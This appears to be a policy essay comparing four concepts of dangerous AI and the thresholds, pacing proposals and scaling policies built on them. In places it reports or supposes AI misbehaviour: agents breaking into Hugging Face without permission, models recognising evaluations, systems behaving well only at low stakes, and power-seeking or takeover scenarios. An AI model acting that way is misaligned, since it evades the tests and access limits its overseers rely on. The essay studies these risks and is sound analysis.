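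The September essay went further and proposed that companies deliberately improve AI more slowly. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of agents. With the models of 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, companies would spend the time on alignment, understanding how models work internally, testing, and running their operations better. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies coordinate, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

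This is a considerable change from January but not a complete reversal, since Amodei had always supported some caution and still opposes a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because people would lose the benefits. It also rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei argues that whether a model helps a terrorist depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how its developers train, examine and restrain it. He believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices.

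His critics find that belief the least supported part of his position. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build such AI safely, or of how the company would discover in time that it could not. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, but that promise depends on the judgment of people with a lot to lose by stopping, and on tests that the models increasingly recognize as tests.

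Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's role in setting the pace. He agrees that competition for customers and investors is making AI more dangerous, and he wants regulation. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A slowdown agreed among the leading companies could protect the public, but it could also keep those companies ahead of their competitors.

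Amodei's January essay supports part of this complaint, since it lists AI companies among the actors who might misuse a country of geniuses to gain power. In Part 2 he also goes beyond self-policing and asks for binding legislation, and in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he says that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution. By then Anthropic had begun working with evaluators inside the company. Mowshowitz thinks AI companies are not giving such evaluators the full access that was promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

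## Which properties each concept treats as decisive

The four authors disagree about which properties make an AI system dangerous. Much of the argument about Amodei's country of geniuses concerns who would own it, but ownership hardly matters to Carlsmith's argument about APS systems, because he worries about systems that do things no designer intended.

### Six properties compared

In the table, "required" means that the definition includes the property. "Assumed" means that the definition leaves it out but the author's argument that the AI is dangerous depends on it. "Irrelevant" means that the argument would hold without it.

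| Property | APS system | PASTA | Drop-in remote worker | Country of geniuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities that count | Required: beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | Required: all the human work that speeds up science and technology | Required: every job a person can do remotely | Required: beats the best humans at almost everything a person can do remotely |
| Planning toward objectives | Required | Irrelevant | Required | Required |
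| Understanding of power | Required | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Assumed |
| Number and speed of copies | Irrelevant | Assumed | Assumed | Required |
| Acceleration of further progress | Irrelevant | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Who directs the system | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Assumed | Assumed |

Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. Planning counts as irrelevant to PASTA, even though somebody has to plan the experiments, because a system can write a plan for an experiment without having any objective of its own, just as a language model can write a business plan on request. Karnofsky's warning about new weapons would hold even if PASTA had no objectives, and no matter who was in charge.

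Karnofsky has to argue separately that PASTA would cause an explosion of progress, even though its definition includes the words "speed up" and so seems to require acceleration. Carlsmith says he focuses less than other writers on very rapid progress, self-improving AI, and one actor coming to dominate the world. His argument could succeed even if AI improved slowly and many companies owned it.

A drop-in worker that could do *any* remote job would have to understand power, since lobbyists and corporate strategists can work from home. But in Aschenbrenner's account, the danger arises from automating AI research, which doesn't require that understanding. Amodei's thought experiment does depend on it. He describes geniuses more capable than any "statesman, or technologist" and asks whether they could dominate the world with superior weapons, which they would first have to develop faster than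 everyone else.

Amodei's definition includes the number of copies, but Aschenbrenner's does not, so a single worker would qualify under his. Aschenbrenner's second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, then supposes that companies could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, or use the same chips to run a million copies at about 100 times human speed. Without those numbers, an automated researcher would add only about as much as one more human researcher.

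### Five imagined systems

Five hypothetical systems illustrate the differences. The research engine exists in millions of copies, answers scientific questions and has no objectives. The lone strategist is superb at strategy and hacking and plans for itself, but does no science. The ten million office agents are competent but don't understand power and can't do research. The ruler's experts outdo the best humans in every field, run laboratories through robots, and obey the one person who owns them. A terrorist has the biological design tool, which only designs biological molecules and organisms.

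| System | APS system? | PASTA? | Drop-in remote worker? | Country of geniuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research engine | No | Yes, if nobody has to fill a gap | No | No |
| Lone strategist | Yes | No | No | No |
| Office agents | No | No | Not quite | No |
| Ruler's experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological design tool | No | No | No | No |

Suppose the research engine can also answer questions about what to study next and how to run the experiment, and ordinary software passes its instructions to laboratory robots. It then counts as PASTA, because people don't have to do any of the steps. If people still had to choose the questions or handle the samples, it would fall just short.

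The engine is not an APS system, although it is better than the best humans at science, one of the tasks Carlsmith lists as bringing power. He might doubt that it could avoid planning, since he points out that even a system that only provides information might do better if it planned which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. Adding software that acts on the engine's answers would also make the combined system look more like a planner. But the engine would still lack strategic awareness if it made plans only about cells and alloys, and never about what it could do with more computers.

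Amodei's definition explicitly excludes the engine, since powerful AI "does not just passively answer questions". The engine isn't a drop-in worker either, because nobody could give it a job and leave it alone for a week. But Aschenbrenner's argument for an intelligence explosion would still apply if someone asked the engine how to build better AI, even though his definition of a drop-in worker excludes it.

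Carlsmith's and Karnofsky's definitions give the opposite results for the lone strategist. It is an APS system because it only has to beat the best humans at "some set of tasks", and a superb strategist must understand power. It isn't PASTA, because it discovers nothing. It isn't a drop-in worker, because it can't do every remote job. Amodei would find it too narrow, and there is only one of it.

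A strategist AI might be dangerous even if it acted alone. Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to Hernán Cortés, who conquered an Aztec empire of several million people with about 500 Spaniards, thanks to better technology and diplomatic cunning. The comparison leaves out the many thousands of local allies who fought alongside Cortés, which weakens the point about numbers but supports the one about diplomacy. A lone AI would likewise need help from people it had persuaded or paid, or hijacked computers on which it could run copies of itself.

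Carlsmith and Karnofsky disagree about these two systems because Carlsmith looks for danger in the goals a system pursues, while Karnofsky finds much of it in what a system makes possible. A government that watched only for APS systems would ignore the research engine even if someone asked it for a new pathogen, and a government that watched only for PASTA would ignore the strategist even if it was breaking into the power grid.

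If the ten million office agents work at human speed for all 168 hours of the week, they do the work of about 42 million people on 40-hour weeks. They don't meet the definition of a drop-in remote worker in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, which also requires the ability to do AI research, though most people would call them that. They also fail Carlsmith's conditions for capability and strategic awareness, and they are too ordinary to count as geniuses. So no definition quite covers them, though they could cause the mass unemployment that Amodei lists among his five risks.

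It might be hard to keep the agents as harmless as they sound. An agent that negotiates with suppliers or draws up a budget needs some idea of what money lets people do. Carlsmith also notes that a sophisticated system might work out strategically important facts from seemingly unrelated information.

All four definitions cover the ruler's experts, but none does so because of the ruler. Carlsmith measures a system's behavior against its designers' intentions. In one of his footnotes, Bob wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and builds Fred, who wants the same. Fred is fully aligned with Bob, even if that is bad for everyone else. If the ruler had the experts built to obey, they would be aligned in the same sense. Carlsmith grants that designers may have bad intentions, but his argument is about systems that depart from their designers' intentions.

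Amodei and Aschenbrenner take the ruler much more seriously. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator with millions of robot police officers, nearly perfect lie detection and an army that never disobeys. Past dictatorships ended partly because people rebelled or officers staged coups, and he thinks this one might never end. The danger comes from the owner, so if the ruler gave the same experts to an elected government that courts could restrain, the world would be much safer, even though all four verdicts would stay the same.

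A biological design tool might help kill millions of people, but none of the four definitions covers it. It may well be better than any biologist at designing a pathogen, which would arguably satisfy Carlsmith's capability condition for APS systems, but it doesn't plan or understand power. It isn't PASTA because it automates only one step of one science. It also can't do a remote worker's job, and it excels at too few things to count as one of the "geniuses in a datacenter".

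Amodei and Aschenbrenner both worry about terrorists helped by AI much more general than a narrow tool. Amodei imagines an obedient AI genius guiding a terrorist, while Aschenbrenner fears that weapons invented with superintelligence will spread to terrorists. A narrow tool could be dangerous before either kind of AI exists, especially if its user already had some training.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) avoids this gap by starting from disasters instead of kinds of AI. It groups extreme scenarios into loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with hacking. The lone strategist, the ruler's experts and the biological tool each clearly fit into this scheme. The paper also notes that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by FEMA, the US disaster agency, involved terrorism, so the list of preparations neglected other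 threats. A definition of dangerous AI based on one route to catastrophe can likewise neglect the others.

### Whether one system would meet every definition

The invented systems were deliberately chosen to meet some of the four definitions but not others. If the systems companies build meet all four at about the same time, a government's choice of definition will matter much less.

Read literally, Aschenbrenner's definition of a drop-in remote worker implies much of what the other concepts require. A system that could do any remote job would have to plan, understand power and do AI research. Carlsmith also requires an APS system to beat the best humans at some tasks, which Aschenbrenner's definition does not. But Aschenbrenner expects AI abilities to be "uneven and peaky". An AI might write code better than the best engineers while it still had blind spots elsewhere, so by the time its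 weakest skill reached human level, its strongest would be far beyond that. Since hacking depends heavily on skill with code, the first true drop-in worker would almost certainly be an APS system.

A drop-in remote worker wouldn't necessarily be PASTA, because some scientific work is physical. Aschenbrenner expects factories to go through a stage in which AI directs human workers before robots replace them. If laboratories go through the same stage, the world will have drop-in workers for a time without PASTA. Amodei's standard for a "country of geniuses" is higher still. A country that met it would contain APS systems and drop-in workers, and with enough robots it would amount to PASTA. But a system can be an APS system without meeting any of the other standards, as the lone strategist is.

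The best reason to expect these abilities to develop together is that long tasks reward all of them. Carlsmith's examples are helping a company grow over five years and managing retirement savings. A research program that lasts for months is similar, because whoever runs it has to choose each experiment in light of the last one and benefits from knowing who controls the equipment and the budget. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might acquire general human abilities, such as learning from textbooks, and then study a science as a student would. An AI that could do that could probably learn accountancy too.

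Customers also want systems that finish tasks. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's observation that people really want to be at their destination, not to get good advice about which route to drive. The leading AI companies have responded by selling general models for everything from programming to office work. The same few families of models now find flaws in ciphers, prove theorems and write business newsletters.

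But training one model for everything has not made it equally good at everything. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored very differently on unfamiliar games and workplace automation. Developers could also aim for narrower systems. Eth and Davidson's Forethought report uses the term ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") for systems that could handle the whole cycle of developing new AI. Such systems could be useless at every other job.

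Carlsmith thinks people could probably get a lot of useful mental work from AI that lacks the dangerous combination of properties. It might not plan coherently, might not understand its own situation, or might pursue goals only a few minutes ahead, which is enough for many commercial tasks. He adds that building an agent from separate parts may make it safer, although his argument would still apply to the agent as a whole.

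The largest companies are trying to automate as much work as they can, so they will probably end up with systems that meet several of the definitions. Until then, the definitions are not interchangeable. The best models of late 2026 come close to meeting Carlsmith's conditions, but they are not yet PASTA or drop-in workers. Narrow tools will also remain available after general systems arrive, so a terrorist could still use a biological design tool.

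### Which would come first

The wording of the definitions suggests part of the order in which AI would meet them. Suppose remote work consists of 1,000 kinds of task, and a new model does 950 of them better than any human. The model easily meets Carlsmith's capability condition, which requires outperforming humans on only some tasks. It still isn't a drop-in remote worker, because that definition requires it to do all the tasks.

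Carlsmith expected APS systems to appear alongside a wide variety of AI systems that didn't meet his conditions, some of which might help people manage the danger. On his account, tools like the research engine and the biological design tool could come before the lone strategist or at the same time. In a later essay, he argues that somewhat weaker AIs would also have changed the world before the first superintelligent agent arrived. Some of those AIs might be guarding the new system at the company that built it.

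Karnofsky's argument implies that change would be gradual until machines took over the last parts of research that needed people, and that progress would then explode.

Aschenbrenner reverses that order. In his account, automated AI researchers would be enough to start the explosion, and the resulting superintelligence would then solve robotics and speed up every other science, which amounts to building PASTA. The explosion he describes requires only the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* lists this loop as one of three that could drive such an explosion, and its central example is the full automation of research at the leading AI companies.

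The drop-in worker is hard to place in this sequence. In his first essay, Aschenbrenner presents it as the form AGI will take by about 2027. In the second, he allows that the first AGIs might be unable to do some kinds of mental work other than AI research, and says that automated AI research would soon remove those limits. In that case, the true drop-in worker would arrive after the automated researcher.

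He also sketches a slower schedule, in case the last parts of a researcher's job are hard to automate. In 2026 or 2027, AI engineers with blind spots would speed up AI research by 1.5 to 2 times. A year later, systems that could do more than 90% of the work would at least triple the speed of research, and a year after that progress would be at least ten times as fast. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed fits the first stage well, but it doesn't show that the later stages will arrive on schedule.

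Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a similar date in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved, a view he says he reached reluctantly.

Amodei also expects AI to reach genius-level ability before it disrupts ordinary office work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that AI "more capable than everyone" might exist in one or two years, while the disruption of entry-level office jobs could take up to five. In later essays, he expects some of the dangers even sooner, starting with cyberattacks by models that are not yet geniuses at everything.

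The evidence from 2026 fits an order in which AI becomes capable of hacking and mathematics first, then AI research, and later general office work. Laboratory work may come last. The disappearance of office jobs would therefore be one of the later warning signs.

The order also affects how much earlier AIs could help people oversee later ones. Carlsmith hopes for this kind of help, which works best if each generation is only slightly more capable than the one before. Aschenbrenner thinks an intelligence explosion might leave time for only one or two large training runs, each combining many improvements that AI researchers had first tested on small models. He finds this "kind of scary" because the next model could be much more capable than any AI available to oversee it.

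## Should danger be tied to one kind of system?

All four concepts assume that much of the danger lies in the AI system itself. Some critics think it lies in what people allow AI to do, and others in what happens to governments and companies once they no longer need people. AI companies have written safety policies around particular harms, such as biological weapons, and can apply these policies without deciding what kind of system a model is.

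### Ability and power

In two 2025 essays, *AI as Normal Technology* and *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a decisive level of capability. They think AI is normal in the way electricity is. It may change almost everything, but over decades, as people find uses for it and reorganize their work. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they redesigned their buildings, which they had arranged around a central steam engine.

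Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first nuclear test was unmistakable, and the United States used the weapon in war three weeks later. They argue that a company announcing AGI tomorrow, under any definition, would give people little reason to act differently the next day.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about risk depends on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is what it is in a position to change. A brilliant strategist in a locked room has capability but no power. AI gets power when people connect it to bank accounts, passwords and machines. People can limit that power by giving a program only the access its task requires, logging what it does, and having a person approve any serious action. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI will have to work reliably in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones, so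 a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail while it could do little harm.

This is most damaging to Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom", which requires companies to adopt drop-in workers quickly. It also counts against Karnofsky's explosion of progress wherever a discovery has to pass through factories and hospitals before it matters. Carlsmith had already granted part of the point, since he thinks the skills that bring power depend on the state of the world.

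The best reply is that some abilities let a system gain power that people haven't given it. Hacking, persuasion and strategy are on Carlsmith's list because a system good enough at them could obtain the passwords, money and helpers that people had refused it. A trial period may also reveal little about a system that behaves well only while the stakes are low, as an employee planning to embezzle might.

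Both sides can cite events from 2026. Anthropic's IPO prospectus lists 88 risk factors, the first of which, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, includes "harmful actions that no user or third party directed". The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no permission to be there. But their activity died down when the test runs ended, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly describe the incident as a security failure with ordinary remedies. AI can evidently gain access that nobody granted, but we don't yet know whether it could keep that access against people trying to take it back.

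The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in the internet's cryptography are a harder case for the "normal technology" view. Someone with a practical attack could harm people who had never adopted AI. Slow adoption increases the danger here, because replacing cryptography takes time. But the two companies' decision to keep their methods secret helps protect the public, and that is the sort of human choice Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize.

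Adoption has also been fast in AI development, where it matters most for Aschenbrenner's argument. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. That doesn't mean 45 times as much research, but a company that builds a model can use it to build another without waiting for insurers and hospitals to reorganize.

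Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no score on a capability test is dangerous in itself. The height of a river doesn't determine whether a town floods either, since that also depends on the levee, but it is still useful to know the height at which the existing levee would fail. A threshold for AI can be useful in the same way if it compares what current models can do with current defenses, and if somebody revises it when either changes. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into making society better at withstanding and recovering from attacks, which is compatible with all four concepts.

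### When people supply the goals

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. The worm had no goals or understanding of power, but its makers had both and spent years planning the attack.

An AI system could serve its owner in the same way. Suppose the owner decided what to attack, when to hide and whom to bribe, and used a system that was superb at hacking and propaganda to carry out each step. If this put one person in permanent control of everyone else, it would be an existential catastrophe, even though the system never chose an objective for itself.

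The owner and the machine could be counted together as an APS system, because Carlsmith allows several parts to add up to one planner. The definition would then cover this case, but it would be less useful because it would group two problems that need different remedies. Governments can stop a person with identity checks, police work and sanctions, but stopping a machine with bad objectives requires research into how training produces those objectives. A person can also direct only so many systems at once, a limit that does not apply to systems that direct themselves.

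Anthropic faced a small version of this problem in May 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes a scientist who used Claude while preparing a grant application about chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe pain. The scientist wanted to create mutations that would help the virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Anthropic became more worried when it found signs that the work was for a military research body. It says it can't always distinguish weapons research from legitimate work such as vaccine development, and it chose to block such research without waiting to be certain.

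Nothing about Claude's own objectives would have settled that case. Karnofsky and Amodei can easily account for it because they worry about what people will do with obedient AI, but Carlsmith's argument leaves it out.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future through many small, reasonable decisions to use AI. This catastrophe could happen without anyone intending harm or any system seizing power, even if each system does exactly what its user asks.

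The argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people. Some are explicit, such as votes, laws and customers' choices. Others arise because institutions need people to function. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. A company needs staff, and a culture needs people to write its songs and spread its ideas. If AI does all this more cheaply, institutions can carry on with less regard for what people want.

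Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon bankrupt it, so it has to keep workers reasonably content. If automation cut that share to 5%, the government could ignore a strike. Political scientists have made a similar argument about oil-rich states, some of which depend little on taxing their citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues think that if people lost influence in one area, they would lose it in others. Companies that no longer employed many people could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suited them. Governments that no longer needed popular support might not resist. AI-made news and entertainment could persuade people that the arrangement was natural. Competition would make it hard for anyone to opt out, because a company that kept its human managers would lose business to one that replaced them.

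One objection is that people who do no paid work often keep their rights. Pensioners, for example, do rather well in many democracies. Norway is also encouraging, because it has kept the strong democratic institutions it built before finding oil. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run its police, courts and army, so neither example shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

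A stronger objection is that if everyone had a loyal and very intelligent AI adviser, people would presumably hear about the danger in time. That would help, but people can know about a shared problem and still not solve it, because each adviser might correctly tell its user to automate before a competitor did.

So far there is more evidence for the early steps of this process than for the loss of control at the end. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint, but much of the increase reflects demand for its products, and the company still depends heavily on its staff. A passage from its share filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), is more telling. Anthropic warns that as Claude does more of the work, the organization "may lose visibility across certain processes" and people may find those processes difficult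 to understand and control, which would be gradual disempowerment within one company.

People could also hand control to AI deliberately. In December 2026, Mowshowitz described a debate over whether they should hand it the future even if it were superintelligent and well-intentioned. He opposes a handover, as did many others in the debate, but he thinks that very strong forces would push toward one and that saying it "is not the plan" does not amount to having a plan.

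Of the four concepts, the drop-in remote worker accommodates gradual disempowerment most easily, because its central feature is replacing people in their jobs, which it could do without wanting power. Aschenbrenner's own argument focuses on automated AI research, but a reader can accept the idea of the worker without accepting the intelligence explosion. Amodei's country of geniuses can also accommodate gradual disempowerment, under economic disruption and indirect effects, and he makes much the same point about labor and political influence.

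PASTA covers only part of the problem, because a society could automate its laboratories and still need people everywhere else. APS systems fit Kulveit's scenario worst, because Carlsmith's fourth premise requires AI to seek power in ways its designers did not intend, and in that scenario people hand over the power themselves.

None of this would show up in a test of one model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. AI companies typically base their capability tests on sudden loss of control, cyberattack, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Noticing gradual loss of control would require measuring society instead, for example how much of a government's revenue comes from taxing wages, or how many important decisions a person could still reverse.

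### Separate thresholds for separate harms

A single threshold may be unsuitable even for dangers that testing a model can reveal. AI systems could hack before they were competent at general office work, and a biological design tool might help to kill millions without meeting any of the four definitions. An alternative is a hazard-specific threshold, which is a level of one dangerous ability that triggers safeguards whatever else the system can do.

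The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of ability and sets two levels for each. A model that reaches "high" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice with basic training make a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
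| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

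The biological levels differ partly in who gets help. A novice has more to learn, so a model may be useful to novices long before it can teach an expert anything. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly used a threshold based on whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic found that older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology, so it gave them lighter safeguards than their successors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

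Autonomy is harder to reduce to a level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lists long-range autonomy as a subject for further research, without thresholds like those in the table. On misalignment, Anthropic argues in the August report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the known misalignment would do little harm, and that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from other kinds of misalignment, but it is less confident that they would stop a model whose severe misalignment had gone unnoticed.

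This resembles Carlsmith's later view, in which danger depends on a system's abilities, its motives and its chance of success. It requires much more judgment than a test score does. Anthropic lists ways the argument could fail, including that its models might recognize tests more often than it thinks.

The best argument for a broad concept is that a list covers only the harms its writers thought of. In a footnote to his June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that with a fixed list, minor requirements may take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the largest risks are never listed. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, said the company would investigate models' hacking ability but set no formal threshold for it. A year later, hacking persuaded Amodei that the risks had arrived.

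Broad concepts can also explain why an item belongs on a list of dangers. Automated AI research, for example, doesn't hurt anyone by itself, but it is listed alongside bioweapons because Karnofsky, Aschenbrenner and others argued that it could bring every other danger sooner.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic has had to act on such an argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4. Zinner explains that there are two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Such a model would be similar to Aschenbrenner's automated researcher. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model in November, does not seem close to this level.

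The other concerns the speed of progress. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the change, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration.

Anthropic took several attempts to define the doubling. Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one year. Readers pointed out that a doubling could mean twice the progress or twice researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1.

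In the growth equation used for PASTA, the pace of progress rises with research effort raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.8, AI would have to make researchers about 2.4 times as productive to double the pace. If λ is one third, as Aschenbrenner's forecast implies, AI would have to make them eight times as productive.

On October 26, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public. In the original version, Anthropic said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In a version filed on November 2, it said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it had not based the decision on observations of current models.

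In a report on Mythos 5.2 dated a day before that amendment, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a particular model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

Evaluators have good reason to let expectations count. If progress doubled in speed overnight and they measured its average speed over the previous 12 months, they would find it only 1.5 times as fast after six months and would need a full year to see the doubling. By then the faster research would have produced another year's worth of models. Anthropic admits in the filing that it has previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

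The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR, which estimated that progress at the company had roughly doubled, saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them.

Even past acceleration was hard to compare with the threshold. In its August report, Anthropic put the speedup at less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the unredacted version that the company's figures implied 1.97, but no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in November that the company seemed to her to have already crossed it.

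Some of the vagueness comes from the wording, since nobody has said how large a "substantial part" is. If progress doubled, and AI caused 40% of the increase while extra chips caused the rest, reasonable people could disagree about whether AI's part was substantial. OpenAI's framework sets its critical threshold at five times the pace of 2024, or at AI that can do the research by itself. A company whose progress had just doubled could meet Anthropic's threshold and be well short of OpenAI's.

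The measures that follow from meeting the threshold are not very strict. Anthropic plans to record its critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by insiders, whether human or AI. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

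Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave many people the impression that the company would stop on its own if a model became too dangerous. The employee who led the version 3 rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was responsible for that impression, and defends the move away from hard commitments. In practice, meeting the threshold serves more as a warning to be careful than as a requirement to stop.

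### Putting thresholds into law

Amodei wants governments to enforce some requirements, since voluntary policies are not binding. His June proposal would require independent testing of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power and would let the government block a release. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes how he revised and extended the proposal in November.

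| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply | Developers of models above a threshold of computing power | Companies at the frontier of AI, but not smaller ones |
| What testers would look for | Danger from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research | Danger in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security |
| What regulators could block | Release | Release, training or internal use |
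| Rule for AI that improves AI | Testing, as one of the four dangers | A waiting period before a much more capable model helps build its successors |
| Limit on the overall pace | None | No training or release beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety |

In June, Amodei proposed limiting the power to block models to the four named dangers and asked for protection against political favoritism. An official who could block any model as "dangerous AI" could use that power against a company the government disliked. A specific list is also easier for a court to enforce.

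The list leaves out two of Amodei's own worries, mass unemployment and the seizure of power. He treats them separately in June, proposing measures such as wage insurance, tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs, and a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. The separation makes sense because testing a model can't show who will own it or who will lose a job because of it.

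Both proposals would still start with a kind of developer or model and only then turn to a hazard. A biological design tool that needed little computing power and came from a small company could escape the testing, however dangerous it was.

The waiting period is the most original part of the November proposal. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. If each model had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, a chain of such models could grow by at most about six a year, or four if the wait were 90 days. The rule would therefore limit Karnofsky's loop even if people disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

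Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. That wait would allow about 26 links, and Amodei says the company may lengthen it. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Under the proposed law, a company might avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements to its own researchers, depending on how "much more capable" is defined.

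Amodei gives no values for the capability thresholds that would limit the overall pace, and would let a qualified agency set them. Mowshowitz supports testing and audits but doubts they would have much force. A company that wanted to satisfy the letter of the law could write an assessment that looked thorough, and he doesn't see how a regulator could specify one that was hard to game.

Others want a single threshold. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control". This is close to what Critch and Krueger called prepotent AI. Both are equally hard to recognize in advance, so regulators would have to choose some measurable ability as a proxy for the danger.

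Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that AI companies set common limits on progress in general, using pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss means better prediction. Companies would not pass each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

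Loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to hack, and a company could make its model much more dangerous without moving closer to the limit.
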